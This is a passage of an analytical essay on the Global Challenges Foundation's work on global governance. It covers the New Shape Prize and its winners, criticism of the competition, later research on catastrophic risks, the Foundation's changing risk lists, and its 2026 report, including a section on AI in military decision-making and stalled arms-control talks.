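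Szombatfalvy's argument matches only half of the report's case about governance. He blames weak governance for making other risks worse but does not mention a world dictatorship or any other harm a global decision-making body might cause.

Since he already held these views, the Foundation's later work on governance need not have come from Pamlin's report. The Foundation's history page goes from its founding in 2012 to a prize competition in 2016 without mentioning the report, and the press release announcing the prize doesn't mention it either. The theme continued after 2015, but these documents do not show that the report influenced the later work.

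### The New Shape Prize

The Foundation launched the competition on 24 November 2016, as it announced in *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016). It offered $5 million for new models of global cooperation. In a second press release (2016), Szombatfalvy said that global risks had "outrun the international system's ability to deal with them". He wanted a decision-making structure that could tackle climate change or nuclear weapons, not a plan for solving either problem.

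The competition focused on climate change, other environmental damage, violent conflict, extreme poverty and population growth. These topics are closer to Szombatfalvy's preface, which mentions the "population explosion", than to Pamlin's list, which includes asteroids and nanotechnology but not poverty or population. In the rules, which Wesley Roe (2016) copied to a gardening mailing list in *Global Challenges Prize 2017*, the organisers stated as fact that weak global governance leads to a "continuous escalation" of many catastrophic risks, and offered only examples as evidence.

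Entrants could propose reforming the United Nations or replacing it. Their model had to reach decisions without crippling delays, ensure that somebody carried them out, and prevent disputes from turning into wars. It also had to be acceptable to major states and possible to introduce within the foreseeable future. These demands are hard to combine, because a major state is unlikely to accept a body that can overrule it. The organisers told entrants that the jury would consider how well they handled such trade-offs.

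They also asked for safeguards against abuse of power, including a way to cancel decisions that went beyond the body's mandate. This was the closest the competition came to addressing Armstrong's worry that a global system could itself do great harm.

By September 2017 the Foundation had received 2,702 entries from 122 countries. According to the International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*, regional panels read them all, and a global panel picked about a hundred semi-finalists and 14 finalists. The finalists included a science fiction author who proposed a league of sustainable cities, a lawyer who wanted to use blockchain, and a Princeton student with a model based on clubs. They presented their ideas in Stockholm in May 2018 to a jury led by Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance.

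The jury chose three winners, and the Foundation gave each of them $600,000. The total of $1.8 million was 36% of the $5 million prize fund. In the original rules, reproduced in Fundit's *New Shape Prize*, a listing on a French research funding site, the Foundation had promised to distribute the fund "in its entirety" and to give at least $1 million to the best "entry or entries". The three awards together met the $1 million minimum.

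The reason for the cut is unclear. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, noted the difference in its report on the ceremony but did not explain it. The Foundation promised to support working groups that would develop the best ideas further, and my guess is that it may have kept some of the money for them.

### What the winners proposed

Former World Bank economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, retired UN environment official Arthur Dahl, and international lawyer Maja Groff proposed a new UN Charter. Under their proposal, voters around the world would directly elect the General Assembly, whose members now represent governments. Representatives of civil society would sit in a second chamber, and the UN would have a standing army.

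An elected assembly would give the public a way to remove the people in charge, which Pamlin left out of his own recommendations. An army would let the UN enforce some decisions without first asking its members for troops. But a directly elected parliament and an army are features of a state, so this proposal comes closest to the world government that Caplan fears.

The proposal would also be very hard to adopt, because two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have to ratify any change to the Charter. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States could therefore each block it, and each has an interest in keeping its veto. The proposal did well in a competition that asked for models acceptable to major states, but it is hard to see why these five would accept it.

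Natalie Samarasinghe, who ran the United Nations Association in the UK, suggested the smaller change of adding businesses, charities, young people and others to existing decision-making bodies throughout the UN. This would bring in more points of view, although companies might gain influence over rules that affect their profits. Soushiant Zanganehpour, a technology entrepreneur, proposed using AI and other tools to help ordinary people deliberate and take part in global decisions, which would make governance less centralised.

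All three winners would give more influence to people outside governments. Ivanova was sympathetic to that idea. In an interview quoted in McCormack Speaks' *Professor Maria Ivanova Served as Chair of Jury*, she said that individual citizens had become part of global governance, along with states and international organisations.

The Charter proposal lasted the longest of the three, though the UN has not adopted the elected assembly or the army. Its authors expanded it into a book, which Cambridge University Press published in January 2020. In the opening chapter, *The Challenges of the 21st Century*, they call for stronger enforcement of international law and describe current forms of cooperation as largely inadequate. Lopez-Claros and Groff also joined the Global Governance Forum, which works on UN reform. The Foundation still supports efforts to change the Charter through the Forum and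 through the Article 109 coalition, named after the Charter article that allows a review conference.

In January 2026, Lopez-Claros and a colleague at the Global Governance Forum praised the Foundation's latest report for its "timely insight". This was not an independent review, because Lopez-Claros had won one of the Foundation's prizes and the Forum was working with the Foundation on Charter reform.

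### Criticism of the competition

Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, liked the idea of using prizes to improve global cooperation but doubted that an essay competition was a good way to do it. In *Rise of the Prize*, he contrasts the competition with the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a privately funded spacecraft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Anybody could check whether a team had succeeded, but judging a plan for world governance is subjective, so even excellent judges may reward the wrong one.

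This criticism is fair, but it would apply to almost any way of choosing between untested constitutions, because nobody can run a trial of a new United Nations. The Foundation could still have asked for smaller ideas that people could test, such as a new voting rule for one UN agency, and its rules did allow awards for partial solutions.

Evanoff also points out that a successful entry could have changed the balance of power between countries. He thinks a sponsor that takes credit for the benefits of that change must accept responsibility for the harm too. This objection would matter more if governments had adopted one of the winning plans.

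### Research on why reform is difficult

A year after the awards, the Foundation funded research that came close to being an argument against its own competition. Sam Daws, a former adviser to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, wrote the ten lessons in *How to save the world* (2019), a work by Together First, a campaign for better global governance. Samarasinghe's organisation provided the campaign's secretariat.

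Daws argues that governments have already agreed on plans for dealing with most catastrophic risks, but do not carry them out because they disagree about interests, priorities and money. There is also no single system of global governance to replace. The Security Council can impose legal obligations on states and the World Trade Organization can settle disputes between its members, but cooperation on climate change is mostly voluntary. He therefore expects "big bang" reforms with no route to political adoption to "stay on the shelf".

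For changes before 2030, Daws recommends building on existing agreements. He accepts that a completely different approach could be valuable, but says anyone who proposes one should explain how to win political support for it. Supporters of an elected General Assembly would have trouble doing that. But Daws also thinks cooperation had been getting worse since 2015, and small improvements to a declining system may not be enough.

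His report treats governance differently from Pamlin's. It lists five catastrophic risks: climate change, ecosystem collapse, pandemics, weapons of mass destruction and new technology. Institutions that "lack inclusivity or accountability" are listed separately as a risk multiplier, as are conflict and poverty.

The Foundation also commissioned a much more detailed study from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024), which first appeared in 2019, maps the treaties, international organisations, expert networks and other groups that deal with eight hazards and two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. For each one, it describes what existing governance covers and where the gaps are.

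They found plenty of rules on nuclear weapons and climate change, but weak enforcement. Other dangers, including cyberwarfare and the development of highly capable AI, had hardly any governance. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or watch for new ones, so the gap Pamlin's GRO was meant to fill remained.

The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and carried out inspections, while the convention on biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no inspections. By the authors' figures, super-volcanic eruptions are much more frequent than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts. They receive less international attention, partly because people might be able to deflect an asteroid but have no way to stop an eruption.

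Researchers could use comparisons like these to test Pamlin's claim that bad governance worsens other risks, because the comparisons describe governance separately from its results. But Rhodes and Kemp do not always separate the two. They treat growing wealth inequality as evidence that the rules on inequality have failed, although inequality could have grown for other reasons.

Rhodes and Kemp recommend giving the UN more capacity for foresight and coordination. They also want researchers to explore "tail risk treaties", in which countries would agree in advance to act much faster if warning signs of a catastrophe appeared. Governments might find it easier to accept strict obligations they do not expect to have to meet, but they would still have to agree on what counted as a warning sign.

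The Foundation also supported the Climate Governance Commission. In the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, Jens Orback, then the Foundation's executive director, presents the Commission's report as a source of feasible, high-impact ideas. He also urges people to consider several risks together instead of one at a time, which a commission on climate alone could only partly do.

### Governance disappears from the list

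The Foundation kept publishing reports on catastrophic risks, but the risks they listed changed a good deal. The table compares Pamlin's list with three later ones. The 2018 entries come from Rhodes and Kemp, who based their categories on that year's report. The 2020 entries come from the contents of *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020).

| Risk | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
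| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ecological collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military decisions only |
| Pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Super-volcanoes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unknown risks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Solar geoengineering | No | Yes | No | No |
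| Synthetic biology and nanotechnology | Yes | No | No | No |
| Global system collapse | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bad global governance | Yes | No | No | No |

Bad governance no longer had its own entry by 2018, but the Foundation remained interested in the subject. The chapters on individual risks in its 2026 report discuss current efforts to govern each risk and the gaps that remain. According to the Foundation's page introducing the report, better global governance is the one point on which all the authors agree.

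The new arrangement avoids the double counting that a separate entry can cause, but it has no category for a world dictatorship. Such a regime might not kill enough people to count as a global catastrophic risk anyway. Rhodes and Kemp cite the Foundation's 2016 report, which defines such a risk as one that could kill at least 10% of the world's population. This threshold is less than half of Pamlin's two billion deaths, but it is still based only on deaths.

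The Foundation's current definition also makes it harder than Pamlin's broader one did to ask whether governance could be harmful. Its page *Global Governance* describes governance as the institutions, rules and norms that "enable international cooperation". By this definition, a world dictatorship would hardly count as global governance, and the obvious way for governance to be bad is for there to be too little of it.

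### The 2026 report on weakening cooperation

The latest edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, came out on 15 December 2025. The Foundation now publishes the report every two years, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), so the next one would be due around the end of 2027.

Three of the Foundation's staff, Eva Mineur, Anna Möller-Loswick and Anja Olin-Pape, wrote the conclusion. They describe the world's capacity to reduce catastrophic risks as "weak at best". They argue that nationalism and rivalry between states are making cooperation harder, and that political deadlock and a lack of money limit what the UN Security Council, the International Criminal Court and environmental agreements can do. They also blame governments for respecting international law selectively.

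To show how uneven governance is, they compare asteroids with a risk they consider far higher, the possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. In January 2025, astronomers estimated a 1.3% chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. This was above the 1% threshold for an international warning, so the UN notified all its members, for the first time under the current system. The estimate rose to 3.1% before further observations reduced it to 0.004% in late February. No comparable system exists for the Atlantic currents.

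The asteroid was only about 60 metres across and could have devastated an area up to 80 kilometres from the impact, so the world has a working procedure even for a regional disaster. But asteroids are an unusually easy case, because no country makes money from them and sharing telescope data costs little. Protecting the Atlantic currents would mean cutting emissions, which many governments and companies have reasons to resist. A warning system would help but would not remove the conflicts of interest that Daws identified.

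The Foundation's staff want earlier warnings, stronger courts and more influence for poorer countries. They also mention partners with specific proposals, such as a UN commissioner for future generations. According to Rhodes and Kemp, a similar proposal for an ombudsman failed at a UN conference in 2012. Supporters of a commissioner will need a better answer to the objections this time. Some of these ideas, particularly early warning, resemble Pamlin's, but they are too common for the resemblance to be evidence of his influence.

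### AI in military decisions

Pamlin's list included AI because people might be unable to control an extremely intelligent system. In the 2026 report, Denise Garcia, a professor of political science at Northeastern University, writes about the narrower danger of software that analyses military intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Several armed forces already use such software.

Garcia explains how this could lead to a war that nobody intended. One country adopts AI to make decisions faster, and its rivals do the same to keep up. In a crisis, leaders have less time to check the software's output. The software may also make mistakes in situations unlike those in its training data, or an enemy may feed it false information. The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons, because a leader could respond to a false alarm by approving an attack before understanding what had happened.

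International rules could slow this race, but diplomats have struggled to agree on any. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons include all the major military powers and work by consensus, so a single country can hold them up. Since 2017 they have produced no binding agreement. More than 50 states have endorsed a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI. In November 2024, 165 countries voted for a UN resolution on military AI and two voted against it, but it created no binding rules either.

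Garcia notes that countries could move the weapons talks to the UN General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough. They might then finish a treaty sooner, but without the major military powers, whose weapons matter most. Such a treaty could still set a norm that makes some uses of AI harder to justify, but it would not bind the countries most likely to start the kind of accidental war she describes.
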